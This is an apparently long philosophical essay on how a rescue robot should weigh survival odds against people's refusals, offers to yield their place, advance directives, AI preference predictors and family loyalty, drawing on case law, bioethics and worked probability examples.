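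The pumps slowed the flooding but didn't stop it, and the ship began to lean to port. The only door for getting on or off was on the starboard side, which was rising away from the water. Wesley Dittes, the Coast Guard officer in command of the rescue boats, feared the ship would roll over without warning and trap everyone inside, so he ordered them all off. Haggerty objected and wanted to discuss other ways to save the ship, but he left with the others after, by his account, a coastguardsman told him they would "subdue [him] physically" if he did not cooperate.

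The last person left the ship at 10:27, and it capsized 55 minutes later, at 11:22. The ship stayed afloat for some time after capsizing, though some reports, such as MarineLink's *USCG May Forcibly Evacuate Vessel in Distress* (2003), say it sank after 55 minutes.

The ship's owner and insurers sued the government for their loss. Their experts argued that the crew could have shut certain doors and kept the ship afloat for at least another 20 hours. A commercial diver was on his way and could have arrived by 10:50. He believed he could plug the hole in a couple of minutes, but the Coast Guard had told him to keep off the radio and had never told Haggerty that the diver was coming. All three judges agreed that this part of the claim should go back to the lower court, but they disagreed about the threat of force.

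Nobody could find an earlier federal case on whether the Coast Guard may remove an unwilling captain. The statute allows the Coast Guard to "perform any and all acts necessary to rescue and aid persons". Campbell read those words in light of state laws, which commonly let officials order people out of buildings during fires and floods, and concluded that Congress had meant to grant a similar power "to rescue a person even against his will in life-threatening circumstances". But removing someone by force is a seizure under the US Constitution, so officers need an objectively reasonable belief that there is a true emergency and an immediate need for help. The situation met that test because the ship was flooding and had no steering, a growing list and a single exit. The government was therefore not liable for the decision to evacuate.

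A footnote adds a reason based on the rescuers' safety rather than Haggerty's own good. Once on the scene, the Coast Guard could hardly have left three men in danger. If the ship had rolled over with the men aboard, Coast Guard crews would have had to attempt a more dangerous rescue.

In his dissent in *Thames Shipyard and Repair Company v. United States*, Torruella (2003) found no such power in the statute, the case law or maritime tradition. The Coast Guard carried out more than 39,000 rescues a year, yet he knew of no earlier case in which the government had claimed this power. He read "any and all acts" as permission to run a rescue service. He argued that the phrase could not authorise everything that might help a rescue, because it plainly did not allow the Coast Guard to shoot a sailor who ignored its advice.

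Torruella also thought fires on land were a poor comparison. An official probably knows more about an approaching storm or fire than a householder does, but a captain knows his own ship better than the coastguardsmen who have just boarded it. Captains have long had the right to refuse salvage, which is help from outsiders in saving a ship, and Torruella argued that the Coast Guard was in the same position as any other volunteer. He objected that the wrong person had made the decision, and expressly did not rely on John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them.

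The 55 minutes suggest that Haggerty could have stayed a good while longer and perhaps saved the ship, but also that Dittes was right to fear a capsize, so they do not settle the dispute. Neither judge asked for anything like an estimated chance of survival. The majority's test is whether a reasonable officer would see a threat to life, and it does not specify how large the threat must be.

Haggerty's case also differs from Spooner's because Haggerty thought he could stay aboard and live, so the officer who overruled him was correcting what might have been a mistake of fact. Spooner knew he might drown and accepted the risk for Sarah's sake. Overruling him meant rejecting his judgment about what was worth dying for. Taking Haggerty off the ship also deprived nobody else of a place in the boat. The decision is therefore good support for rescuers who remove someone who underestimates the danger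 when there is room for everyone, but much weaker support for a robot that saves an unwilling man and leaves a child.

### If Spooner gives up his claim

The deontological argument for obeying Spooner is that his claim to rescue belongs to him, so he can presumably waive it, just as someone who is owed money can forgive the debt. If he does, Sarah's claim is the only one left. The robot then only has to decide whether an 11% chance of saving her is worth trying for, and it obviously is when the alternative is to do nothing for her.

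*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* can strengthen this argument. It holds that a rescuer may leave one victim because saving the other fulfils a duty. If Spooner has released the robot from its duty to him, saving him fulfils no duty and cannot excuse leaving Sarah. The robot would then wrong Sarah by going to Spooner, though it would not have wronged her if he had said nothing.

Utilitarians reply that a waiver does not change the results of saving someone or letting them die. Spooner can release the robot from a duty to him, but his life is still worth saving, and a rescuer can have an excellent reason to save someone even without a duty to do so. Robots that accepted such offers would save fewer people. The generosity of the people who died is a reason to admire them, but a utilitarian would not see it as a reason to let them drown.

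The two sides disagree about whether a duty to one person can outweigh a greater good that nobody is owed. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* assumes that normally only another duty can override a duty. To show how strict the duty of rescue is, it describes a man hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where he is to direct famine relief. If he stops to save a drowning child, he will miss the plane, the relief operation will stall, and more people will die. The paper holds that he must stop. Readers who agree have some reason to think that the robot must go to Sarah once Spooner has released it from its duty to him, but those who think the man should catch the plane are unlikely to be persuaded by a waiver. The comparison isn't exact, because the famine victims are far away, whereas Spooner is drowning in front of the robot.

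However, utilitarians who measure good by how far people get what they want can't dismiss Spooner's words so easily. He wanted the robot to save Sarah, and presumably she did too. To defend rescuing him instead, they would have to show that he would later be glad of it, or that the wishes he would have over the rest of his life outweigh the one he shouted in the water.

### Does he mean it?

Eburn's conditions for a binding refusal are also a sensible test for giving up one's place, but they are hard to apply to a shout from a sinking car. The law would presume that Spooner had capacity, though pain, cold or a blow to the head could have taken it away. It is more doubtful that he was informed, because he did not know the odds and may have thought that Sarah was as likely to live as he was. The robot could have told him that it had time to save only one of them and that his chance was 45%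 and hers 11%, then asked whether he still wanted it to go to her, but it might not have had the few seconds this would take.

If Sarah had been the one shouting "save him", the robot should have been much more cautious about obeying. Age is one reason a person may be unable to consent to or refuse treatment, and few people would let a frightened twelve-year-old give up her life.

Designers should not treat an offer to give up a place as itself a sign of panic, because capacity depends on whether a person understands a decision, not on whether the decision is wise. If software infers incapacity from a willingness to die, nobody can give up their place. A terrified person is arguably more likely to call for their own rescue.

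Pressure from other people is harder to deal with. A machine that accepts offers to yield gives bystanders a reason to demand them. A son may look at his father and wait for him to offer his place. An old woman who has heard for years that she is a burden may give up her place before anyone asks, and so may a disabled man who remembers pandemic plans that put patients like him last. A driver may feel he deserves to drown because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that he caused the crash. All of these people could pass a test of capacity, and some would sincerely want to give up their place.

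If a rescue service ignored every offer to give up a place, nobody would have a reason to pressure others into making one, but the service would also overrule people who had considered their decision carefully. Some families pressure patients to refuse treatment, but the law does not disregard all refusals for that reason. A rescue service could at least check its records for signs of pressure. If nearly all the people who gave up their places were old, poor or disabled, it would have good reason to suspect that many had not chosen freely.

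When first aiders doubt a refusal, they can usually treat the patient, because nobody else pays if they are wrong. In the river, Sarah pays. Suppose a designer wants the robot to respect a valid offer and ignore an invalid one, and let p be the probability that Spooner's offer is valid. If the robot goes to Sarah, it has an 11% chance of saving someone with a claim to rescue, whatever Spooner meant. If it goes to Spooner, it can save someone with a claim only if his offer was invalid, so the chance is 45% × (1 − p). Going to Sarah is better when

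11% > 45% × (1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 1 − 11/45, or about 76%. If Sarah's chance were 40%, the robot would need to be only about 11% sure that Spooner's offer was valid. If hers were 1%, it would need to be about 98% sure.

This calculation gives no value to saving a man who has validly given up his claim, which utilitarians would reject. But it gives the survival chances a role that a deontologist could accept. The more Spooner's offer would lower the expected number of survivors, the surer the machine should be that he means it. Many bioethicists favour a similar sliding scale for medical treatment, on which a more dangerous refusal requires clearer evidence of capacity. Estimating p is difficult, though. A robot whose only evidence is two shouted words could hardly defend a figure of 76%, and neither could a human diver.

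### A third car in the river

Suppose again that a third car is in the water. This time its driver, Maya, has a 40% chance of survival, and the robot can save only one person. If Spooner clearly means to yield to Sarah, the right choice depends on whether he can give her his place or can only refuse rescue for himself.

| Effect of Spooner's words | Robot goes to | Chance of saving a life |
|---|---|---|
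| None | Spooner | 45% |
| They remove him from the ranking | Maya | 40% |
| They give his place to Sarah | Sarah | 11% |

These numbers understate the case for rescuing Sarah in Spooner's place. If the person at the front of a queue swaps with the person at the back, the people in between wait no longer than before. Maya was not going to be rescued while Spooner was ahead of her, so she is no worse off with Sarah there instead. She loses only the place she would have gained if Spooner had dropped out. This argument works only if Sarah takes no longer to free than Spooner. If the robot has time for two rescues, and it can free Spooner in three minutes but needs ten for Sarah, Maya could die because of the swap.

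However, the robot put Spooner first because it could do the most for him, not because he had waited in a queue, and he cannot pass that reason on to Sarah. A patient with an urgent referral to a surgeon can cancel the appointment but cannot give it to a friend with a sore knee. Australian Emergency Law's point that a rescue crew's time does not belong to the person in the car also counts against letting Spooner choose who is next.

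Living donors can give a kidney to a named person even if a stranger on the waiting list would benefit more, but the kidney is part of the donor's body and could not be allocated without the gift. Organs from people who have died are a closer comparison to rescue, since a public service normally decides who gets them. When 21-year-old Laura Ashworth died in England in 2008, her kidneys went to strangers under the rules of the time, although her mother needed a transplant. British guidance later allowed requests on behalf of a close relative or friend, provided that the donation does not depend on the request and nobody else is in desperately urgent need. Under the same rule, a rescue machine could not send Sarah ahead of Maya, who will drown without help.

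People who can choose a recipient can also exclude others. In 1998, a hospital in Sheffield accepted organs that a family had offered on condition that they went to white patients, and an official inquiry condemned the arrangement. If people in danger could hand over their places, some would choose recipients out of similar prejudice, and the machine would carry out those choices.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a more general argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what people want for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what they want others to have. Suppose a town must choose between building a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, the swimmers benefit twice, from their own wish to swim and from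 other people's approval. Counting external preferences would also let racists reduce what the people they despise receive. Dworkin argued that utilitarians who want each person to count equally should exclude such preferences.

Spooner's wish that Sarah should live is an external preference. If it counts in her favour, two people's preferences support her and only one supports Maya, because Spooner happened to notice Sarah. But his wish not to use his own place concerns what he receives, so a machine can respect that wish without counting his wish for Sarah. Dworkin was writing about political decisions, but applied to the river, his distinction would let Spooner step aside without letting him choose his replacement. If only Spooner and Sarah were in the water, Sarah would still be next, but if Maya were there too, Maya would be.

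Sending the robot to Maya could wrong Spooner, though, because he may have been willing to die for a child but not for whichever adult came next. If he offered his place only to Sarah, and the rules do not allow handovers, he is still first, with a 45% chance of survival, and giving his place to Maya would take it without his agreement. So the robot should go to Maya only if it has good reason to think he would step aside for anyone. Otherwise, it should go to Sarah if the rules allow handovers and to Spooner if they do not.

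### When may a machine overrule someone?

Utilitarians would let a machine overrule a refusal if forcing help on the person would do more good than leaving them. They would have to consider the person's distress, the danger if the person fights back, and what else the machine could do with the time. When other people are waiting, it will often do more good to leave someone who refuses and help somebody who will cooperate. A utilitarian might also support a rule of obeying refusals if people would otherwise be afraid to call for help.

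When someone offers their place to another person, a utilitarian would overrule them if rescuing them would do more good. Some utilitarians treat respect for people's choices as a good in itself, which can change the answer. Spooner had a 45% chance of survival and Sarah had an 11% chance, so respecting his choice would have to be worth more than 34% of a life to justify sending the robot to her. If her chance had been 40%, it would have to be worth more than 5%.

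A deontologist would respect a person's stated wish by default, but it may not be valid if the person lacks capacity, misunderstands the danger or did not foresee what has since happened. Serious danger to others can also justify force, as with the crews who might have had to go back for Haggerty. A good chance of survival cannot justify force by itself. It makes a mistake about the person's wish more serious, so the machine should check that wish more carefully. Once the machine has established that a refusal is valid, a 45% chance of survival no more justifies dragging Spooner out than a 4.5% chance would.

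Giving up a place also requires someone who can benefit. If Sarah has already drowned, or nobody could free her in time, she cannot use the place Spooner offered her. He never said that he wanted to die, so the robot should rescue him even if he is still shouting her name. If he had refused rescue outright, his refusal would stand whether or not she was alive. Designers would therefore have to decide how low a chance must be before a rescue counts as futile, and Ciaffa's warning about stretching the word "futile" applies here. If they set the threshold at 15%, the robot would treat Sarah as beyond saving and overrule Spooner every time.

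## What should the machine do when it cannot ask?

Spooner could shout instructions to the robot, but if the crash had knocked him out, it would have had none to obey or overrule. It would have faced much the same problem if he had been awake but inaudible behind closed glass, or if asking him would have taken the time it needed to free anyone. In any of these situations, a rescuer has to act on an assumption about what the person wants.

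### Necessity

The legal basis for treating an unconscious person is necessity, not "implied consent". The blog Australian Emergency Law points out that someone who rolls up a sleeve in a vaccination queue implies consent, but an unconscious person has done nothing that implies it. The blog relies on *Re F*, in which the House of Lords (1989) considered whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a woman whose mental disability prevented her from consenting. Lord Goff, one of the judges, could not excuse surgery as ordinary daily contact, such as jostling in a street, so he justified it by necessity. In his simplest example, a man who drags another out of the path of a vehicle commits no wrong.

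Eburn describes limits based on the person's best interests and known wishes. Goff also required that it be impracticable to communicate with the person. A rescuer may not step in if someone more suitable is available and willing to act. Known wishes rule out a rescue only if the person is able to form them rationally.

Necessity depends on whether communication is practicable, so it can cover a man behind glass as well as an unconscious one. But it would hardly excuse a robot that had a loudspeaker and ten seconds to spare but had not been programmed to ask. Necessity also applies to each person separately. It would have allowed the robot to pull an unconscious Spooner from his car, or Sarah from hers, but it gives no reason to go to either of them first.

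In the blood transfusion case, *Malette v Shulman*, the Canadian court said the rule is based on the assumption that a reasonable patient would want emergency help if she could ask for it. But Malette, who reached hospital unconscious after a car crash, had a signed card in her purse refusing blood. The doctor's defence failed because of the card, even though it was undated and unwitnessed.

The assumption that a patient wants treatment is a good one for most people. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 people to imagine having a stroke, and 195 of them wanted a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their surrogates guessed correctly in 192 cases, while a program that always answered "yes" would have been right in 195.

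### Wishes written down beforehand

In an advance directive, a person states what treatment they want if they later cannot speak. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance refusal binds doctors if it is valid and applies to the treatment. *Advance directives* explains that a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it holds even if the person's life is at risk. A person cannot use a directive to demand treatment. The directive lapses if they withdraw it, later give someone else authority over the same decision, or do something clearly inconsistent with it.

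A rescue machine would rarely reach the point of checking these conditions. Most people have no directive, and existing ones often don't cover what has happened, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. A refusal of ventilation in the last stages of cancer doesn't show what the person would want in a sinking car. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) write in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that clinicians often cannot access forms that patients completed elsewhere. The form may also be out of date, since about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

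The Act mostly resolves doubt in favour of treatment. Under its rules on advance decisions to refuse treatment, a doctor who treats is not liable unless satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists. Life-sustaining treatment can also continue while a court decides. But a doctor who reasonably believes that such a refusal exists is not liable for withholding treatment either. A doctor who reasonably believes there is a refusal but isn't certain therefore seems to be protected either way. In a hospital with spare beds, that doctor should presumably treat. If another patient needs the only bed, the case for treating is much weaker.

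### The Save Other Souls directive

Ordinary advance directives let people refuse treatment they don't want. In April 2020 Andrea Kittrell, an ear, nose and throat specialist in Lynchburg, Virginia, launched one that let people give up scarce treatment so others could have it, through a nonprofit called Save Other Souls. According to Next Avenue's *Directing Doctors to Treat Others With COVID-19 First*, signers told their carers to "direct resources to others than to me". They could tick any of three boxes to say what they would give up in a shortage: critical equipment such as ventilators, medication other than palliative drugs, or critical care in a hospital. They would receive palliative care instead.

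Save Other Souls' *What are the COVID-19 SOS Directive options?* limits the directive to a declared emergency with a shortage. Signers would get the same care as everyone else until they could no longer communicate and needed something they had listed. They could change their minds at any time and carry a wallet card to show medical staff. Hospitals did not have to follow the directive.

There is little evidence that people use the directive. The signers are anonymous, so nobody knows how many there are, and the few people who volunteered information after downloading the form were all women over 60. One of them, Winnona Merritt, a gardener who was almost 83, ticked all three boxes and said she wanted to let doctors "off the hook". Kittrell said she would not sign yet because she wanted her children to have a mother. Save Other Souls acknowledges that perhaps nobody will ever use the directive,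 and expresses hope that it will at least get people talking.

Matthew Wynia, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, objected to the tick-boxes because they let a patient accept a ventilator but give up medication, and nobody can be on a ventilator without sedation and pain relief. He advised signers to talk first to someone who might be there when the decision was made. Kittrell replied that the form was guidance for triage, not a refusal of care.

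The form names no recipient, so it avoids the problem of letting people choose who replaces them. If Spooner had signed something similar for road accidents, the robot would have gone to the next person in its ranking, Sarah in the film, or Maya if the third car were there. The form makes a difference only if the signer would otherwise have been chosen. For that reason, Michael Gillette, a bioethicist Kittrell consulted, thought it might interest very healthy people.

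### Choosing the settings in advance

Some writers on self-driving cars want people to choose a machine's ethical rules in advance. The philosopher Jason Millar imagined a car about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips into its path. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argued in 2014 that an engineer who settles this question for every passenger is like a doctor who makes end-of-life decisions without asking the patient. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", which passengers could turn towards protecting themselves or others, or set in the middle to give everyone equal weight.

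Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller objected that personal settings could leave everyone worse off than a single compulsory one. Suppose that everyone owns a car and also walks, and that each year one car in a million must kill either its only passenger or two pedestrians. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way is one in a million if every car spares the pedestrians, and two in a million if every car protects its passenger. But my setting controls only my own car, so whatever other people choose, I lower my risk by one in a million if I switch to protecting myself. Everyone has the same reason to switch, and if they all do, each person's risk of dying this way doubles.

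A rescue robot doesn't belong to the people it rescues, and if everyone in the river has chosen "save me first", their settings don't help it choose between them. A service could offer only settings that let people give way to others, so nobody could use them to gain priority. Giving way could still lead to more deaths, but a setting could limit that risk. For example, Spooner might have chosen to yield to any child whose chance of survival was at least a fifth of his own. Sarah's was about a quarter of his, so the robot would have gone to her. If he had set the limit at a half, it would have gone to him.

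A choice made calmly at home is better evidence of someone's wishes than a shout during an emergency, and it could also show whether they would give up their place to anybody or only to a child. The service would have to decide which recipients to allow, or some people would use the settings to exclude groups they dislike. Pressure would still be a problem, especially if a care home handed its residents the form.

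### Software that predicts what people want

Most people will never choose any settings, just as most never write a directive. When patients cannot speak, doctors usually ask a relative, who is supposed to decide as the patient would have. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies that tested how well this works. Patients said what they would want in imaginary emergencies, and their relatives or other representatives separately guessed the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the representative or had discussed the subject with them.

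Shalowitz and colleagues compared these guesses with a simple rule that took no account of who the patient was. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they do not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the human representatives 78.4%.

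People may make these mistakes partly because they consult their own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about unconscious 85-year-olds. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Even when a patient had a directive requesting treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia.

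In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller proposal, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their background, values and treatment wishes, then use a statistical model to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would probably choose. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version, a language model trained further on one person's emails, interviews, health records or other data. Its output might include, for instance, a man's past statement that he would never want to live unable to talk to his family.

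In recent tests, models have predicted patients' preferences moderately well. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and even a model that used only demographic data was more accurate than the participants' partners. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could predict patients' choices between donor kidneys. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80% after seeing five. But the patients were synthetic, and a statistical model generated their choices, which may have been more regular than those of real people.

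Sim and colleagues reported a higher figure, 86.7%. Fifteen people in Singapore told a language model about their values, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios before seeing the model's recommendation. They said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the model's reasons. The model therefore predicted only 56 of the 75 original choices, or 75%. The lower figure is the relevant one for unconscious patients, because they can't be persuaded by the model's reasons.

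Software trained on hospital records could do worse than these tests suggest. In one study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, the care orders in patients' records agreed with their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such orders would learn what doctors wrote down rather than what patients said they wanted. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients in particular, so software could repeat or worsen existing inequalities.

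### Does a predicted wish count like a stated one?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. More accurate software helps answer only the factual question.

A utilitarian who cares about satisfying people's preferences would weigh a predicted wish by how likely it is to be correct. A deontologist who thinks that Spooner could give up his claim would require him to have actually done so, because someone who would forgive a debt if asked has not yet forgiven it. On this view, a prediction may help to show what is good for an unconscious patient, but it cannot release the robot from its duty to him.

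Goff's "known wishes" do not have to be in writing. Spooner's oldest friend might be on the bridge, certain that he would want the girl saved. If he had told his friend this, she would be reporting a stated wish, and it would be odd to ignore her because he had never filled in a form. If she had only inferred it from his character, she would be in the same position as the software, and the studies of relatives suggest that she should be less certain.

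*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is good evidence of what a patient wanted, people can use it without a personalised predictor, and if there is none, the predictor has nothing personal to work from. The argument is weaker at a disaster, where nobody has time to read through a stranger's emails. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that would avoid much of the problem, in which the software drafts an advance directive while the person is well, and the person corrects and approves it. The approved directive is a stated wish, and the software has only saved the person some work in writing it.

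### When the two forecasts disagree

Nearly everyone wants to live, so the difficult case is a person who has a good chance of surviving but whom the software expects to refuse help or give up their place. None of the studies above tested whether software can predict who would give up their place to a stranger.

Suppose it could do so as accurately as the best Swiss model predicted wishes about resuscitation, and was right 70.6% of the time both about people who would yield and about people who would not. Suppose also that one person in twenty would yield to a trapped child. Among the people whom the software labelled as willing, the proportion who really were would be

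(0.05 × 0.706) / (0.05 × 0.706 + 0.95 × 0.294),

or about 11%. Most of the labels would be wrong, because unwilling people are so much more common. With survival chances of 45% and 11%, the robot needed to be about 76% sure of Spooner's offer before going to Sarah. Even if a predicted offer counted as much as a spoken one, the software could provide that assurance only if about 56% of people in his position would yield. If Sarah's chance were 40%, the robot would need to be only 11% sure, and this weak evidence would be just about enough.

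The forecasts of survival and of wishes can also share an error. People's wishes depend heavily on the condition they expect to be left in, as Shalowitz and colleagues' rule assumes. If a machine overestimates the brain damage of a man who has been under water, it may give him a lower chance of survival and also predict that he would not want to be saved, so the same mistake would look like two reasons to leave him.

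When nobody else is waiting, the machine should rescue an unconscious person despite a predicted refusal. Doctors and relatives can look for a directive later and stop treatment if they find one, but they cannot undo a decision to leave someone in the water. When others are waiting, using predicted refusals to choose between people with nearly equal survival chances risks ranking them by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and religion, which predictors of this kind draw on. If many women over 80 decline intensive care, the software could move an unconscious woman of 82 down the order because of what other women want. A rescue service that had promised not to rank people by age could then do so while believing that it was respecting their wishes. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using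 such software, but some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities.

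## Should family ties and loyalty change the order?

Most philosophers accept that a father may save his drowning daughter instead of two drowning strangers, as Tenenbaum notes in *Can't Kant Count?* (2023), although one more person dies. They disagree about how far this permission extends. Derek Parfit denied that it covers casual acquaintances, while Kieran Setiya has argued that nobody needs a reason to love someone, which would leave no limit on whom the permission covers.

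William Godwin rejected the permission altogether in 1793. He imagined a fire that threatened a chambermaid and Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings he expected to improve thousands of readers. He held that the rescuer should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's wife or mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002).

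Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality* groups defenders of family ties by what they treat as special: the projects that give a person's life meaning, the relationship itself, or the individual the person loves. Many also think a parent has a duty to put their child first and would wrong the child by not doing so.

None of this so far helps someone who pleads for another person. A woman who shouts "My son is upstairs, get him first" is asking a rescuer who doesn't love her son to give him the same priority she would.

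### One thought too many

Charles Fried imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, both in equal danger. Fried argued that the man may fairly choose his wife because luck decides whose spouse is in a position to help, as in a lottery. Bernard Williams replied that a man who looks for such a justification has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would think only that she was his wife, not also that people in his position may save their wives.

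Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, describes a reply from followers of Kant, who think people should act only on principles they could accept for everyone. They say the man can save his wife out of love without consulting any principle, so long as he would notice and stop if saving her were wrong. Callcut tests this reply by making the man the captain of the ship and putting a group of passengers in the water. A captain owes all his passengers equal treatment, so he apparently has to leave his wife. Callcut doubts that a man who deeply loved her could do that, or that he should be able to.

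Williams's remark is a poor guide to designing machines, though. According to Smyth (2020), in *Integration and authority*, Williams was concerned more with how moral theories fit into human lives than with how people should think in emergencies. A robot has no marriage that looking for a justification could damage. Its designers are choosing a rule for every situation of a certain kind, so they should consider whether the rule is permissible in situations of that kind.

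### Does the permission pass to a rescuer?

Lange points out that permission to favour a friend belongs to that friend's friends, and not necessarily to anyone else. Whether a robot can act on a father's permission depends partly on where the permission comes from. If it comes from his love, a robot that doesn't love his daughter doesn't have it. Velleman thinks the man should save his wife because of the commitments and mutual dependence of their marriage, and essentially not because of love. Callcut finds this implausible, but it would make the permission easier to pass on, since people can keep commitments through others. For example, a father who has promised to protect his daughter can keep his promise just as well by sending a strong swimmer to save her.

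That explains why he may send help, but not why a lifeguard on a public beach should favour his daughter. The answer depends on whom the rescuer works for.

**A public rescue service.** Common-sense morality requires impartiality mainly from people in certain roles, such as judges and representatives of public institutions. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, argue that an institution owes help to everyone it serves, so fairness to the others limits how much it may spend on one person. If the mother and the stranger both pay for the robot through taxes, her love for her son doesn't entitle her to a larger share of its help.

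Rulli and Millum do allow professionals some loyalty. A doctor may favour her own patients, up to a point, even when the same resources would do more good elsewhere. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Oregon's public health insurance refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Rulli and Millum think the state might have been justified in refusing, and the doctor of a patient like Coby might still have been justified in pressing for treatment. Both could be justified because one party sets the priorities and another argues for the patient. If a robot both sets the order and carries people out, nobody argues for the patient in front of it unless the service gives that job to a human.

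Such loyalty comes from being responsible for someone, not from being related to them, so it might protect a person whom the robot has already started to help. In Tenenbaum's example, Sam is wading out to save a baby, Chris, who has just smiled at her, when a lifeguard phones to say that two babies are drowning in another pond. Tenenbaum thinks that she may continue, although she should have gone to the two if she had known about them at the start. He argues that human lives have dignity rather than a price, so the chance to save two does not cancel her reason to save Chris. Savulescu and colleagues would have a robot turn back for a better prospect. Sam's case is more persuasive than a robot's because she would have to abandon a smiling child, and that would presumably not trouble a robot. But Tenenbaum's argument relies on Chris's worth, not Sam's feelings, so if it is right, a robot that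 is already cutting a man free may finish freeing him.

**A household robot.** A mother may throw a rope to her own son first, and a robot she owns is arguably just a more capable tool, so it may also put her family first. For the same reason, it should do nothing that she may not do herself, such as pulling a stranger off a ladder to reach her son sooner. Lange notes that some philosophers let people inflict more harm for their own child's sake than for a stranger's, but a manufacturer would be unwise to build that permission into a robot. The owner also has the ordinary duty to save a life when doing so requires little sacrifice, so once her family is safe, she should send the robot back for the neighbours.

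A harder objection concerns people without such a robot. Samuel Scheffler, whose argument Lange summarises, imagined a society of three people in which two become close. The third person misses out on the friendship and also loses priority, because each friend now puts the other first. Household robots would add a third loss for anyone who couldn't afford one. Fried's comparison with a lottery doesn't answer this objection, because owning a robot is much less a matter of luck than having a husband on deck.

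Soldiers take risks for one another partly because they expect their comrades to come for them, and a military unit whose autonomous vehicles went to strangers first might lose that trust. Researchers have also measured a preference among medics for their own unit, though the preference alone does not justify building it into a machine. Loyalty is a reasonable basis for deciding which unit's vehicle fetches which soldiers, but a much weaker reason to drive past a wounded villager who is closer to death, because the villager never joined the soldiers' agreement to rescue one another.

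Eskens (2023), in *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, discusses a similar conflict between soldiers and civilians. An aircrew that bombs from high altitude is safer from gunfire but more likely to kill civilians by accident. Jeff McMahan argues that civilians may have to bear some of this risk if the operation is meant to save them and leaves them better off overall. Other civilians could validly object to bearing it. Eskens adds that the argument no longer applies to someone whom the operation has already failed to help. A system that puts its own unit ahead of wounded villagers could therefore seldom rely on this argument, because the villagers have already been harmed.

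### A mother, her son and a stranger

Suppose a flood has trapped three people in separate houses. Ruth has a 60% chance of survival if a robot reaches her, her son Danny has 30%, and Paul, a stranger to them both, has 50%. The robot carries one person at a time, every trip takes the same time, and anyone it leaves behind dies. Ruth shouts, "Get my son first!" The table gives the expected number of lives saved if the robot has time for one trip or two.

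| Rule | Order | One trip | Two trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict impartiality | Ruth, Paul, Danny | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Ruth yields, but cannot choose who replaces her | Paul, Danny, Ruth | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ruth yields and swaps places with Danny | Danny, Paul, Ruth | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Robot serves the family | Ruth, Danny, Paul | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Robot serves the family and follows Ruth's plea | Danny, Ruth, Paul | 0.30 | 0.90 |

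An impartial robot ignores the plea, because Ruth's love for Danny does not change anyone's chance of survival. If she gives up her place, the order depends on who receives it, but Paul is never worse off than under strict impartiality. He would have died anyway if the robot had time for only one trip, and he is still rescued if it has time for two. A robot that serves the family harms him only if it has time for exactly two trips, in which case his chance of survival falls from 50% to zero.

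Ruth is pleading for Danny to be fetched first, not offering her own life. But if the robot fetches him first, she will die if it has time for only one trip, or if it has time for two and makes the second for Paul. She may not know that, so the robot should tell her and ask again if it can. If it can't, it should not assume that she has given up her place. Her relationship to Danny is still useful evidence of what she meant. Eskens recalls McMahan's example of a mother who is about to be killed by her son and asks a bystander not to defend her, because the defence would harm him. The bystander should probably respect that, whereas a woman who risks her life for a stranger has not shown that she would rather die than let the stranger die. On the calculation used for Spooner, a robot choosing only between Ruth and Danny would need to be more than 50% sure that she meant to give up her place.

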